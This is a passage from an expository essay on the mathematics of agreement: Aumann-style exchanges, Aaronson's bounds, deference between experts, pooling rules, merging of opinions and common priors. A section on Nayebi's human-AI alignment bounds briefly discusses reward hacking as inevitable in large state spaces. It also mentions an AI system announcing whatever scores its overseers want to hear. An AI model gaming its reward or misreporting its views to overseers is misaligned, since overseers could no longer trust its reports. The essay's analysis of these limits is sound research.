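Paula starts by saying 25%. The claim is true in a quarter of the cases in every row, so Quentin learns nothing. He also says 25%, but he would have said 100% in column 4 and 0% in column 5, so Paula can rule out both columns. Without them, she would say 100% in row 4 and 0% in row 5. When she repeats 25%, Quentin can rule out those rows. He would then say 100% in column 2 and 0% in column 3, so when he repeats 25%, Paula knows they are in column 1. In row 1, that leaves nine cases where the claim is true and three where it is false. She says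 75%, and Quentin agrees.

They agreed from the start, but their opinions became common knowledge only at the end. Two people who stop talking as soon as their opinions match may therefore stop too early. Prolonged disagreement can also be misleading. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that, for any number of steps, there is a case where two people repeat the same conflicting opinions until the last step and then agree.

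Their later paper generalises this. Any finite list of announcements could be the start of a conversation between two rational people with a common prior, provided that nobody contradicts a speaker who has said 0% or 100%. A speaker could be 99.9999% sure of a claim and then 99.9999% sure of its opposite. We therefore can't use a transcript of two people's probabilities alone to show that they are irrational. But the theorem shows only that some prior and some evidence would fit the transcript, not that this explanation is likely for any real argument.

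These long conversations depend on coincidences. Bob says 1/3 in two different cells only because all the states are equally likely. If state 6 were 10% less likely than each of the others, he would say 34.5% in {4, 5, 6} and 33.3% in {1, 2, 3}, and Carly could identify his cell from his first announcement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such coincidences have probability zero if the prior is drawn at random. Without such a coincidence, one exchange brings both people to the opinion they would have reached by pooling their evidence. Carly has to hear the exact number, though, because if Bob rounded his forecasts to the nearest 5%, he would say 35% in both cells.

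### How many messages they need

Real forecasters give rounded numbers and can have a huge amount of evidence. If Alice and Bob each know 1,000 yes-or-no facts, there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so it is useless to guarantee only that their conversation will end before they run out of states. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* proves that the conversation can be short if approximate agreement is enough. He had initially suspected that honest, rational people disagree because reaching agreement would take too long.

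Suppose Alice and Bob want to reach a point where the probability that they differ by more than ε is at most δ. If they take turns to announce their exact forecasts, they need at most

1 / (δε²)

messages. For example, they can expect to be within 25 percentage points of each other with probability at least 75% after no more than 64 messages. For 10 points and 90%, the limit is 1,000. Neither figure depends on how much evidence they have.

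The proof relies on the fact that each forecaster should expect the other's next forecast to equal their own on average, which few people expect when they enter an argument. Aaronson imagines that Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050, and Alice replies that the chance is 90%. She should expect his next forecast to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but if she expected a lower average, she would be expecting his extra evidence to count against her own forecast, and she should already have lowered it.

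It follows that, averaging over all states,

average of (Bob's new forecast)² − average of (Alice's forecast)² = average of (the gap between them)²

The average square of a forecaster's forecasts measures how much the forecaster knows. On a question with even odds, it is 0.25 for someone who always says 50% and 0.5 for someone who always knows the answer. Kay's average square is 0.1 before she hears from Ben. After hearing her forecast, Ben knows whether there is a leak, and his average square is 2/11, or about 0.18. The difference, about 0.08, equals the average squared gap between her forecast and his new one.

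If Alice and Bob still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average squared gap between their forecasts is more than δε². Each message then raises the average squared forecast by more than δε². Since forecasts lie between 0 and 1, that average can't exceed 1, so at most 1/(δε²) messages can be sent while they differ this much. More evidence doesn't raise this limit, because forecasts still lie between 0 and 1.

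An exact forecast could take unlimited digits to write down, so Aaronson also considered messages of only two bits. He imagines an onlooker, Charlie, who shares the prior and hears every message but has no evidence of his own. Alice and Bob can both work out Charlie's forecast. Each of them says "high" if their own forecast is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. The number of messages still grows only in proportion to 1/(δε²), although the constant in his proof is 3,072, which he did not try to reduce. For agreement within 10 points with probability 90%, that allows up to about three million messages.

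Alice and Bob can agree with so little communication because they need only match each other, whether or not their shared forecast is accurate. To estimate a typical function of all their evidence to within 0.1, they would have to exchange a number of bits proportional to the amount of evidence. Exact agreement can also require them to exchange everything they know. Aaronson's guarantee is an average over the prior, so their forecasts may still be far apart at the end of the conversation in states that both consider very unlikely. If the prior is badly wrong, the true state could be one of these.

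Simply stating forecasts isn't always the quickest way to agree. In one of Aaronson's examples, Alice has a list x₁, x₂, … and Bob has a list y₁, y₂, …, with every entry equally likely to be 1 or −1. They estimate a quantity that starts at 1/2 and adds 2ε times each of x₁, x₁y₁, y₁x₂, x₂y₂ and so on. Alice's first forecast reveals x₁, so Bob can work out x₁y₁ and moves his forecast 2ε away from hers. His reply reveals y₁, so she can work out y₁x₂ and moves 2ε away from him. Each later message closes the current gap but creates a new one in the same way, and they need almost 1/ε² messages to agree.

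Two messages would have been enough. Alice and Bob could each send the beginning of their list in one message, replacing more of the entries with random ones further down the list until only noise remained. If they stopped abruptly, the last entry would leave them 2ε apart. Fading out would instead leave many tiny disagreements that mostly cancel.

### What the computation costs

Even a short conversation can require a lot of computation. To update on a message exactly, Alice may have to add up probabilities over all the states. Aaronson proposes that she instead estimate her forecast by drawing random states that fit what she knows, as a pollster estimates a vote by sampling.

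If her true forecast is very close to the boundary between two messages, a tiny sampling error could make her say "high" instead of "medium", and Bob would draw the wrong conclusion. Aaronson solves this by having both add random noise to their messages. The noise is large enough to hide sampling errors but small enough that they still agree after a number of messages proportional to 1/(δε²).

His standard for success is that a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees everything Alice and Bob know and say, must be almost unable to tell them from perfect Bayesians. Without such a standard, Alice and Bob could agree simply by ignoring their evidence and both saying 50%.

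The number of samples the agents need does not depend on the amount of evidence, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Before any constant factor, that exponent is a billion when δ and ε are both 0.1, and about 262,000 when both are 0.25. Aaronson accepts that the procedure is impractical, though he expected others to improve it. He still concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement and that differences in people's priors deserve more attention. His result supports the claim about complexity for the length of the conversation. For the computation, it shows only that the amount required need not grow with the evidence, and that amount is still too large for anyone to use the method. Some later protocols avoid the problem by requiring the agents only to be calibrated.

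### Humans and AI systems without a common prior

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), the computer scientist Aran Nayebi applies this approach to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Nayebi asks how long humans and AI systems would have to communicate before they agreed about what is desirable. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as honesty and harmlessness. Each objective gives each of the D possible states of a task a score between 0 and 1. The agents exchange their expected scores until, with high probability, every pair's expected scores are within ε of each other on every objective. Unlike Aaronson's agents, they can start with different priors.

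The main upper bound, in the version that Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, presents, is a number of messages of order

MN²D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

For two agents and one objective, this reduces to D + 1/(ε²δ²), ignoring constants. The first term covers the messages the agents exchange until a single prior fits all their opinions. Each of the N agents can narrow down her information at most about D times, and Nayebi allows about N messages each time. The agents then adopt that prior and follow Aaronson's procedure, which accounts for the second term.

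Without a common prior, the amount of possible evidence matters again. With ε and δ at 0.1, the second term for two agents is 10,000. D is about a million if 20 yes-or-no facts describe the state of the task, and about 10³⁰ if 100 do. Nayebi also proves that communication proportional to D is unavoidable for one class of protocols, in which the agents first construct a common prior in a particular way and no single bit changes the odds by more than a fixed factor.

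The first stage of the upper bound relies on a lemma that while the agents disagree, one of them will soon learn something from the others' messages. This seems too strong when priors differ. Suppose two agents have no private evidence, and their different priors lead one to expect a score of 0.3 and the other 0.7. Each will announce the same number in every state, so neither learns anything, and they could repeat 0.3 and 0.7 forever. The bound seems to need a further assumption that excludes such agents.

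A separate lower bound applies to every protocol. In the worst case, N agents with M objectives must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, however intelligent they are. This bound grows only in proportion to the number of objectives. With five objectives, ten agents and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives about 3,300 bits, or roughly 400 bytes, ignoring an unknown constant factor. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should agree on a short list of objectives instead, but the number of bits becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is enormous, as in Nayebi's extreme case where there are about as many objectives as states.

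The results for agents with limited computing power are more worrying. Like Aaronson's, these agents learn about the possible states by sampling. If rare states matter, the computation required can grow exponentially with D, and in one of Nayebi's examples it takes more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Finite samples also tend to miss rare states where the AI system would do serious harm. For example, 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a million cases. Nayebi argues that some reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what people wanted, is therefore inevitable in large state spaces. He recommends concentrating tests on the situations where failure would be most dangerous.

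Nayebi's agents are honest and update rationally. He describes this as a best case, since agreement can only be harder if agents misreport their opinions. By that reasoning, the lower bounds also hold for dishonest agents, but the upper bounds don't cover an AI system that announces whatever scores its overseers want to hear. Matching scores from such a system would be no evidence that it shared its overseers' objectives.

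## Two advisers who each treat the other as an expert

Most of the results so far assume that two people have a common prior. Philosophers often start instead from how far one person trusts another's opinions. Under certain conditions, such trust guarantees that a common prior exists. The timing of the trust also matters, because deferring to an adviser before anyone has spoken is a much weaker assumption than still deferring to him afterwards.

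### Before and after the opinions are known

Suppose a landlord owns the 11 houses that Kay and Ben inspected for leaks. He knows how common leaks are but has inspected nothing. If he hears only Kay's forecast, he should adopt it, because she knows everything he does and has also inspected a pipe. The same is true of Ben's. The landlord therefore defers to each of them individually, although he knows that they will contradict each other in two houses. Burdzy and Pitman call two forecasts coherent when there is a single prior whose holder would defer to each of them in this way.

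Coherence still rules out some patterns of disagreement. If Al gave rain a probability of 2/3 on exactly the days when Bert gave it 1/3, someone who deferred to both would have to expect rain on both two thirds and one third of those days. Burdzy and Pitman show that if two forecasts always add up to 1, they are coherent only if both are always 1/2.

Now suppose Dr Ames and Dr Boyd know each other's current probabilities for the disease, a and b, and each still defers to the other. Then

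a = P(disease), for Ames = P(disease | Boyd's probability is b), for Ames = b

b = P(disease), for Boyd = P(disease | Ames's probability is a), for Boyd = a

The middle step in each line holds because conditioning on something you already know changes nothing. Either line alone therefore shows that full deference rules out a known disagreement.

The equations apply to the doctors' current opinions. If Ames said 30% and Boyd said 70%, and each adopted the other's number, they would still disagree. Mutual deference implies that their opinions can settle only when they match, but it doesn't determine the number they settle on. With two positive tests, for example, both doctors were at 50% before they settled at 80%.

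### A lemma about expected opinions

Under some conditions, two people must agree even if neither knows exactly what the other thinks. Let X and Y be their probabilities for some claim. Suppose that, under a single probability distribution, the expected value of Y given X is X, and the expected value of X given Y is Y. Then X = Y with probability one.

To prove this, Gallow first works out the mean of XY. Whenever X has the value x, the mean of Y is x, so the mean of XY is x². Averaging over all the values of X gives E[XY] = E[X²], where E stands for the mean. The same argument with X and Y exchanged gives E[XY] = E[Y²]. Therefore

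E[(X − Y)²] = E[X²] − 2E[XY] + E[Y²] = 0

A square is never negative, so its mean can be zero only if X and Y are equal with probability one.

When there are finitely many possible opinions, we can also see this by starting with the highest one. Suppose the highest probability that either person ever gives is 90%. When X is 90%, the mean of Y must be 90%, and since Y is never higher, it must be exactly 90% in every such case. The same is true with X and Y exchanged, so whenever one person gives 90%, the other does too. We can set those cases aside and repeat the argument for the next-highest opinion, and so on.

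Kay and Ben can differ because their forecasts don't meet the lemma's condition. For the ten houses where Kay says 10%, Ben says 100% once and 10% nine times, so his forecasts for them average 19%.

### Deferring to two forecasters and averaging them

Gallow uses the lemma to show that three attractive policies conflict. If you hear only Al's forecast, you adopt it. If you hear only Bert's, you adopt that. If you hear both, you take a weighted average, with fixed positive weights α and β that add up to 1:

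C(rain | Al says a and Bert says b) = αa + βb

If your probabilities obey the usual axioms, you can follow all three policies only if you are certain that the two forecasts will be identical. Suppose you have heard only that Al says a. Your probability for rain is then αa plus β times the forecast you expect from Bert. Deference to Al requires this sum to equal a, so you must expect a from Bert on average. By the same reasoning, if you have heard only Bert's forecast, you must expect Al's to match it on average. The lemma then implies that the two forecasts never differ.

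The proof requires the averaging formula to hold even when the forecasts are equal, so you must say 1/3 when both forecasters say 1/3. This requirement causes the whole conflict in Gallow's example. A friend has seen both forecasts and remembers that each contained the number 1/3, but can't remember whether either was for rain or for shine. Each forecaster's probability for rain is therefore 1/3 or 2/3. Deference to Al requires the chance of rain to be 1/3 overall on the days when he says 1/3. It is 1/3 on those days when Bert agrees, so it must also be 1/3 when Bert says 2/3. But by the same argument, deference to Bert makes the chance of rain 2/3 on days when Al says 1/3 and Bert says 2/3, so there can be no such days. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on them.

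Someone who averages the forecasts only when they differ can avoid the conflict. The following figures cover 18 days and describe two forecasters whose errors are independent of each other.

| Al's forecast | Bert's forecast | Days | Rainy days | Chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 5 | 4 | 80% |

Al forecasts a 1/3 chance of rain on nine days, and it rains on three of them. He forecasts 2/3 on the other nine, and it rains on six. Bert's record is the same, so you can defer to either of them when you hear only his forecast. When they differ, the chance of rain is the average of their forecasts, 1/2. As a result, the chance is below 1/3 when both say 1/3 and above 2/3 when both say 2/3.

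Gallow finds it implausible that anyone should depart from a forecast that both experts share, and would rather give up deferring to each one individually. You could, for example, treat the four pairs of forecasts as equally likely and average the two forecasts in every case. If you then heard only that Al says 1/3, you would give rain a probability of 5/12, or about 42%. Or you could rank the experts and always follow Al when you know his forecast. Gallow thinks ranking suits objective chances, since Monday's chance of rain on Thursday makes Sunday's irrelevant. It also suits two forecasters if one knows everything the other does. But when each has evidence of their own, as in the table, the evidence supports departing from their shared forecast.

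### How deference supplies a common prior

Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior, and deference can provide one. Let π be Ames's prior over the eight states in the doctors' table. Suppose that before seeing any evidence she defers to the whole of Boyd's posterior distribution. For every distribution ρ that he might end up with,

π(any claim | Boyd's posterior distribution is ρ) = the probability that ρ gives that claim

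Suppose also that Boyd is always certain of his own evidence. His posterior then gives probability 1 to the cell of his partition that he is in, so it is different in each cell. Learning his posterior is therefore equivalent to learning his cell, and the equation implies that his posterior is π conditioned on that cell. Ames's posterior is π conditioned on her own cell, because π is her prior and she updates by Bayes' rule. Since both posteriors come from conditioning π, it is a common prior.

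Boyd need not have started with the same prior as Ames. In the doctors' table, 32% of scans are positive. Suppose Boyd mistakenly thinks that 50% are, but agrees with the table about the patients within each group. His initial probability for the disease is then about 28%, while hers is 20%. Once he has read the scan, his posterior is still 50% or 6%, as in the table, so Ames's prior still accounts for both doctors' posteriors. Boyd doesn't have to defer to Ames in return. If he learned only that her probability for the disease was 50%, his own would be 61%, given his prior.

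If the doctors' posteriors then become common knowledge, Aumann's theorem implies that they are equal. The argument needs several conditions:

- Ames's prior is π in every state, unlike that of Lederman's character Odds, whose prior varied with the state.
- Each doctor's evidence divides the states into separate cells, and π gives every cell a positive probability.
- Ames updates by conditioning, and Boyd is certain of his own evidence.
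- Ames defers to Boyd about everything in the model, including what the tests show.

The last condition is stronger than it may look. Suppose Boyd gives the disease a probability of 50% whether his scan is faint or sharp, while Ames's prior gives it 40% after a faint scan and 60% after a sharp one. If she thinks the two kinds of scan are equally likely, she defers to his probability for the disease, because she expects half the patients for whom he says 50% to be sick. But if they both see the same faint scan, she says 40% and he says 50%, and they can go on disagreeing with full knowledge of each other's opinions. She deferred to him about the disease but not about the claim that the patient is sick and the scan is faint. Boyd gives that claim 50% only when the scan is faint, and she then gives it 40%.

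### One claim at a time or all at once

Ames could defer to Boyd's probability for every claim, one claim at a time, or to Boyd's entire probability distribution. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, calls the first local deference and the second global deference. (Other philosophers use "local" for deference on some questions but not others.) Global deference always implies local deference, and the reverse is almost true.

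*A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (Gaifman, 1986) gives the exception. There are three states, arranged in a circle, which the listener thinks equally likely. In each state, the expert divides his probability between that state and the next.

| True state | Expert's probability for 1 | For 2 | For 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

If the listener learns only that the expert gives state 2 a probability of 1/2, she can rule out state 3. States 1 and 2 remain equally likely, so she also gives state 2 a probability of 1/2. Her probability would likewise match his if she learned only his probability for any other claim about the three states, so she defers to him locally. But if she learns his whole distribution, she can use the table to identify the true state. When he divides his probability between states 2 and 3, she becomes certain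 of state 2, although he gives it only 1/2. The expert can't identify the true state this way because he isn't sure what his own distribution is.

Gallow proves that the two kinds of deference are equivalent except for experts with this circular pattern, where in each state the expert assigns probability one half to that state and one half to the next. The circle can contain three or more states.

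Even this exception disappears if someone also tosses a fair coin that has nothing to do with the three states. The expert now gives probability 1/4 to each of four combinations of state and coin. Take the claim that the state is 1, or that it is 2 and the coin landed heads. He gives this claim a probability of 1/4 only in state 2, so local deference requires the listener to give heads a probability of 1/4 conditional on state 2. The same argument with tails in place of heads requires her to give tails 1/4 as well. She can't do both, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. Gallow concludes that nobody has a good reason to defer locally but not globally. That seems right, since whether an expert deserves deference shouldn't depend on whether we mention an irrelevant coin.

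### Trust without full deference

*Deference Done Better* calls an expert modest if he isn't certain that his own opinions are the expert ones. Gaifman's expert is modest in this sense. Nobody can defer globally to an expert who might be modest. Suppose he is only 70% sure what the expert distribution is. A listener who conditions on what that distribution is will be 100% sure of it, so she can't match his 70%.

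Under a popular repair, the listener adopts the opinions the expert would have if he learned which distribution was the expert's. But this allows her to "defer" to someone who is always wrong. For example, an expert might always give 80% probability to the false one of two states. Learning his own distribution would reveal the true state to him, so the listener can satisfy the new condition. Yet if she let him choose between even bets on the two states, he would always choose the losing one.

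*Deference Done Better* proposes a condition called total trust. For any quantity and any number t, your estimate of the quantity must be at least t, given that the expert's estimate is at least t. It follows that your estimate must be at most t, given that his is at most t. Suppose you think two states, a and b, are equally likely, and the expert gives 90% to a when a is true and 80% to b when b is true. Hearing his exact distribution would make you certain of the true state, so you don't defer to him in the strict sense. But you can trust him totally, because he is closer to the truth than you are in either state. The paper proves that total trust is equivalent to preferring his decisions to your own in every choice. Total trust is also equivalent to expecting his estimates to be more accurate than yours on every measure in a broad class.

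When an adviser is an expert only on certain questions, trust can be weaker than deference even if he is sure what his own opinions are. Suppose you think four states equally likely, and the adviser is an expert on whether a certain claim is true. The claim is true in states 1 and 2 and false in states 3 and 4. He is certain of the correct answer in states 1 and 4. In states 2 and 3, he gives the claim 60%, but you would give it only 50% on hearing this. You would still rather let him decide whether to pay 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. He would buy it in the first three states, gaining you 45 cents in states 1 and 2 and losing you 55 cents in state 3. If you decided by yourself, you would refuse the ticket and gain nothing.

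This weaker trust does not guarantee agreement. If the expert announces 60%, your probability is 50%, and you can both know this without either of you changing your probability. You no longer trust him after the announcement, since you would refuse the 55-cent ticket that he would buy. If you knew his probability was 60% and still trusted him about the claim, yours would have to be at least 60% and at most 60%. As with full deference, trust that persists after opinions are known rules out disagreement, but trust beforehand may not persist.

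### When two advisers both say 90%

Suppose two calibrated advisers with independent evidence both give a claim a probability of 90%, and you would have said 50% before hearing from them. Out of 1,000 claims that you would have given 50%, 500 are true. If each adviser says either 90% or 10%, both say 90% for 405 of the true claims (81% of 500) and for 5 of the false ones (1% of 500). When both say 90%, the claim is therefore true 405 times out of 410, or 98.8% of the time, which is higher than the 90% average of their opinions.

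Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend a simple rule that gives the Bayesian answer here. The rule multiplies odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 90% gives odds of 9, and 9 × 9 = 81, which corresponds to a probability of 81/82, or 98.8%. In terms of two probabilities p and q, the result is

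pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The rule agrees with Bayes' rule if you think the chance that a colleague reports q is proportional to q when the claim is true and to 1 − q when it is false. You then consider a report of 90% nine times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false, whatever your own evidence is.

Easwaran and colleagues call it synergy when the final opinion lies outside the range of the original ones. In their example, borrowed from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident that a dose is correct and then learns that an equally qualified colleague, working separately, is 96% confident. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though the colleague has just confirmed the dose. Multiplying their odds raises it to 99.9%. The exact figure depends on the assumptions behind multiplying the odds, but Bayes' rule requires the doctor to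 become more confident if the colleague is more likely to report 96% when the dose is right than when it is wrong.

Another fault of averaging is that the result can depend on the order in which you meet your colleagues. Suppose your probability is 30%, one colleague's is 50% and another's is 80%. Averaging with each in turn takes you to 60% if you meet the 50% colleague first, and to 52.5% otherwise. Multiplying the odds gives 63% in either order. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove in *Jeffrey Pooling* that multiplying the odds is the only standard rule for which the order makes no difference, provided you then update your other opinions to fit the revised one in a standard way.

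Averaging can also create a dependence between events that both people consider independent. Suppose you think two coins each have a 1/3 chance of landing heads, your colleague thinks each has a 2/3 chance, and you both consider the tosses independent. After averaging your and your colleague's probabilities for the four possible outcomes, you would give the second coin a 1/2 chance of heads, but a 5/9 chance if you learned that the first had landed heads.

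One reason to multiply your probabilities by a colleague's is that this can add their evidence to your own. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Updating on the evidence of others*, credit the philosopher Dietrich with showing this for opinions about objective chances. Suppose two people initially think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. One then sees three heads and one tail, and the other sees five heads and two tails. If they multiply their probabilities for each possible bias and rescale the results to add up to 1, they get the opinion of someone who has seen all eight heads and three tails.

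Defenders of averaging have answers to some of these objections. The philosopher Cohen suggests averaging afresh over everyone you have met so far. This would remove the effect of order, but you would have to remember how many people had already influenced each of your opinions. For the coins, the mathematician Carl Wagner recommends averaging the chances of heads first and then calculating the probabilities of the outcomes. Easwaran and colleagues object that this only avoids the rule when it gives the wrong answer, and doesn't explain how the rule itself could give the right one.

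A better reply is that 98.8% depends on the advisers' evidence being independent. If they had read the same report, a second 90% would add nothing to the first, and multiplying would count the report twice. Many defenders of averaging are also thinking of colleagues who share all their evidence and differ only in how they judge it. In *Mixing Expert Opinion*, Weatherson (2024) argues that even someone who would defer to either of two experts can't tell how to combine their opinions without a view about how the experts are related.

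The combined probability also depends on the advisers' prior. If both began with the same prior, each opinion already includes it, so we have to divide the product of their odds by the prior odds to avoid counting it twice. The table shows the result when both say 90% and their evidence is independent.

| Shared prior | Probability after both say 90% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 90% |
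| 95% | 81% |

If both advisers report 90% and the prior was also 90%, neither has learned anything that changed their mind, so the answer is still 90%. If the prior was 95%, both have found evidence against the claim, and together they should lower your confidence further than either would alone. In the doctors' case, Ames and Boyd both said 50%, so multiplying their odds without correcting for the prior gives 50%. Dividing by the prior odds of 1/4 gives odds of 4, or 80%, which matches their table. Easwaran and colleagues offer their simple rule only as a shortcut, and they adjust it for cases where the advisers share background knowledge.

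Whether the advisers have already talked to each other also matters. Gallow's forecasters discuss their provisional forecasts before they publish, and statisticians often recommend averaging for groups whose members have already explained their reasons to one another. If two advisers had independent evidence, started from a prior of 50% and each reached 90% alone, an honest exchange would move them both to 98.8%. If they still say 90% after exchanging all their evidence, then their combined evidence supports 90%, and a listener who multiplied their odds would count that evidence twice.

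## Two people who read the same evidence differently

Most of the people in the earlier cases disagreed because each had evidence the other lacked, so they could learn from each other's opinions. Two people who have seen the same evidence can't learn from each other in this way. If they disagree about how to read it, more evidence may not help them agree.

Suppose Nora and Tom want to know whether a water sample contains lead, and each starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it does. A machine tests the sample repeatedly, reporting yes or no each time. Each report has a 70% chance of being right if the machine's wiring is correct, and a 30% chance if somebody has reversed it. Nora thinks there is a 90% chance that the wiring is correct, while Tom thinks there is a 10% chance. Both think the wiring has nothing to do with whether the sample contains lead. The table shows how each of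 them would divide 100 such cases.

| | Long-run share of yes | Nora | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, correct wiring | 70% | 45 | 5 |
| Lead, reversed wiring | 30% | 5 | 45 |
| No lead, correct wiring | 30% | 45 | 5 |
| No lead, reversed wiring | 70% | 5 | 45 |

After many thousands of reports, the share of yes reports settles at 70%, which rules out the two middle rows. Nora has 45 cases left with lead and five without, so she gives lead a probability of 90%. Tom has five with lead and 45 without, so he gives it 10%. They agreed until they switched the machine on, and the first yes moved Nora to 66% and Tom to 34%.

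Telling each other their probabilities doesn't help, because each knows the other's view of the wiring and can predict what the other will say. They could even have foreseen that they would finish 80 points apart, because if the share of yes had settled at 30% instead, Nora would have ended at 10% and Tom at 90%. People with a common prior can't differ by more than 50 points on average, so Nora and Tom don't have a common prior.

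### When shared data bring forecasts together

The philosophers Nielsen and Stewart call the view that shared evidence resolves disagreement between rational people "the optimistic thesis about learning," according to *Change My View?* (2026), a paper on persuasion in online debate. The view's main mathematical support is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. It concerns two people who watch the same endless stream of data but start with different probabilities, P and Q, for what it will contain.

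The theorem has one main condition, called absolute continuity: Q must give zero probability to every event that has zero probability under P. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, the person with Q can then be certain that their forecasts of the entire future will merge. If the condition also holds with P and Q exchanged, both people can be certain of this. To merge, in Liang's statement of the theorem, is for the largest value of

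|P(D) − Q(D)|

over all future events D to shrink towards zero, where P and Q now take account of the data so far.

Two people may disagree about the bias of a coin, but if they agree about which sets of biases have zero probability, their forecasts will merge as they watch it land. The condition fails if one is certain that the coin lands heads 50% of the time and the other is certain that it does so 70% of the time. Each gives zero probability to the other's view of the bias, so they will forecast 50% and 70% for every toss, no matter how many they watch. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

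Nora and Tom meet the condition, since both give all four rows of the table a positive probability. Their forecasts merge, because both come to expect the machine to report yes 70% of the time. However, the theorem covers only what the machine will report, and they disagree about why it reports this. Correct wiring with lead and reversed wiring without lead predict exactly the same reports, so no number of reports can favour one over the other. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, point out that people usually care more about the underlying facts than about future data. Economists judging a policy, for instance, want to know what it will do, not what estimates other researchers will publish.

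Nora and Tom could settle their dispute with a different kind of evidence. They could run the machine on water they had added lead to themselves. The share of "yes" results would show them how the machine is wired, and they would then agree about the original sample too.

### Small doubts about how to read the data

Nora and Tom have very different views of the wiring. One might expect people who almost agree about how to read the evidence to end up almost agreeing about the claim, but Acemoglu and colleagues show that this can fail. They use a formula for a person's opinion after unlimited data. For a claim that is either true or false, it amounts to

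final odds = initial odds × f(observed share, if the claim is true) / f(observed share, if the claim is false)

where f measures how likely the person thought that long-run share was. In the wiring example, Nora's final odds are 1 × 0.9/0.1 = 9, or 90%. The formula depends on a ratio, so it matters how a person divides her probability between two explanations even if she considered both extremely unlikely.

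One of the paper's examples shows the effect of this. In a version with a new machine, Nora is 99.9% sure that its accuracy is within 0.1 percentage points of 70%, and Tom is 99.9% sure that it is within 0.1 points of 71%. Each spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over every accuracy from 0% to 100%. Both again start at 50% for lead, and the share of yes answers again settles at 70%.

Nora becomes almost certain that the sample contains lead. Tom expected a share of about 71% with lead and 29% without it, and 70% fits neither. He concludes that the machine is one of the rare ones whose accuracy could be anything. For such a machine, he considers 70% accuracy with lead and 30% accuracy without lead equally likely, so his confidence that the sample contains lead returns to 50%. If the share had settled at 71%, Tom would have become almost certain and Nora would have gone back to 50%. Before they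 start, each is therefore almost certain of learning the truth and almost certain that the other will not.

This disagreement takes a long time to appear. After 1,000 reports, nobody can reliably tell 70% from 71%, and both are more than 99.9% sure of lead. Tom loses his confidence only after tens or hundreds of thousands of reports. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when doubts are small enough, opinions stay close for a long middle period, even if they later diverge.

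Their main theorem is that this problem can arise in any model where people start out certain how to read the data. We can always add arbitrarily small doubts that make both people almost sure they will disagree substantially and permanently. The paper defends reactions like Tom's, which may seem strange because he gives up on a machine that is only one point less accurate than he expected. It describes a university president who hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate with three articles in it would impress her, and one with five would impress her more, but if a candidate had 2,000, she would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal.

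The theorem shows that whether small doubts have this effect depends on how quickly a person's probabilities fall as we move away from the accuracy she expects. If Tom's doubts followed a narrow bell curve around 71%, he would consider an accuracy of 70% vastly more likely than one of 30%, and he would stay sure of lead. Disagreement can last if his probabilities fall more slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. In one such case, by the paper's formula, people who expected accuracies of 60% and 80% end up about 20 points apart, but people who expected 70% and 71% end up less than 0.1 points apart. Large disagreements between people with nearly identical expectations therefore require a special pattern of doubt, like Tom's sudden drop from near certainty to complete ignorance.

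### Whether different priors can be rational

Economists often justify common priors by arguing that long shared experience would bring people's opinions together. The results on small doubts weaken this argument. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have their own preferences but not their own probabilities. The standard theory of rational choice, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, derives both separately for each person. If economists let Nora like tea more than Tom does, perhaps they should also let her trust machines more than he does.

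A defender of common priors can reply that a belief about whether the wiring is reversed can be mistaken, unlike a taste for tea. This shows that either Nora or Tom is closer to the truth, but not that either was unreasonable before they could check. Another worry is that a theory allowing different priors could explain any behaviour. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in denying that "anything can happen" without common priors. Nora and Tom's case supports this, since their priors differ but both must end up forecasting yes 70% of the time.

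*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) argues that people can't rationally have different priors if they agree about where those priors came from. Suppose you give a new business a 70% chance of success and your sister gives it 40%, based on the same information. You both think that you differ because you inherited a gene for optimism and she inherited one for pessimism, and that it could as easily have been the other way round.

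Hanson imagines the opinions you would have had before you knew which prior you would get, and calls these your pre-prior. His condition, pre-rationality, is that your prior must match your pre-prior once you take account of everyone's priors:

q₁(claim | your prior is p₁ and your sister's is p₂) = p₁(claim)

Your pre-prior, q₁, must give the business a 70% chance of success if you got the optimism gene and your sister got the other one. In the reverse case, your prior would have been 40%, so q₁ must give 40%. But you think the genes have nothing to do with whether the business succeeds, so q₁ should give the same probability in both cases. To keep your 70%, you would have to believe that you tend to get the optimism gene when optimism is justified, and that your sister's gene gives you no further information about the business once you know your own.

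The argument assumes only that each person's own opinions are consistent with each other, so you and your sister can have different pre-priors. If Hanson is right, people who accept the usual account of genetic inheritance can't use it to justify different priors. He thinks the same is true of beliefs that children copy from the adults around them.

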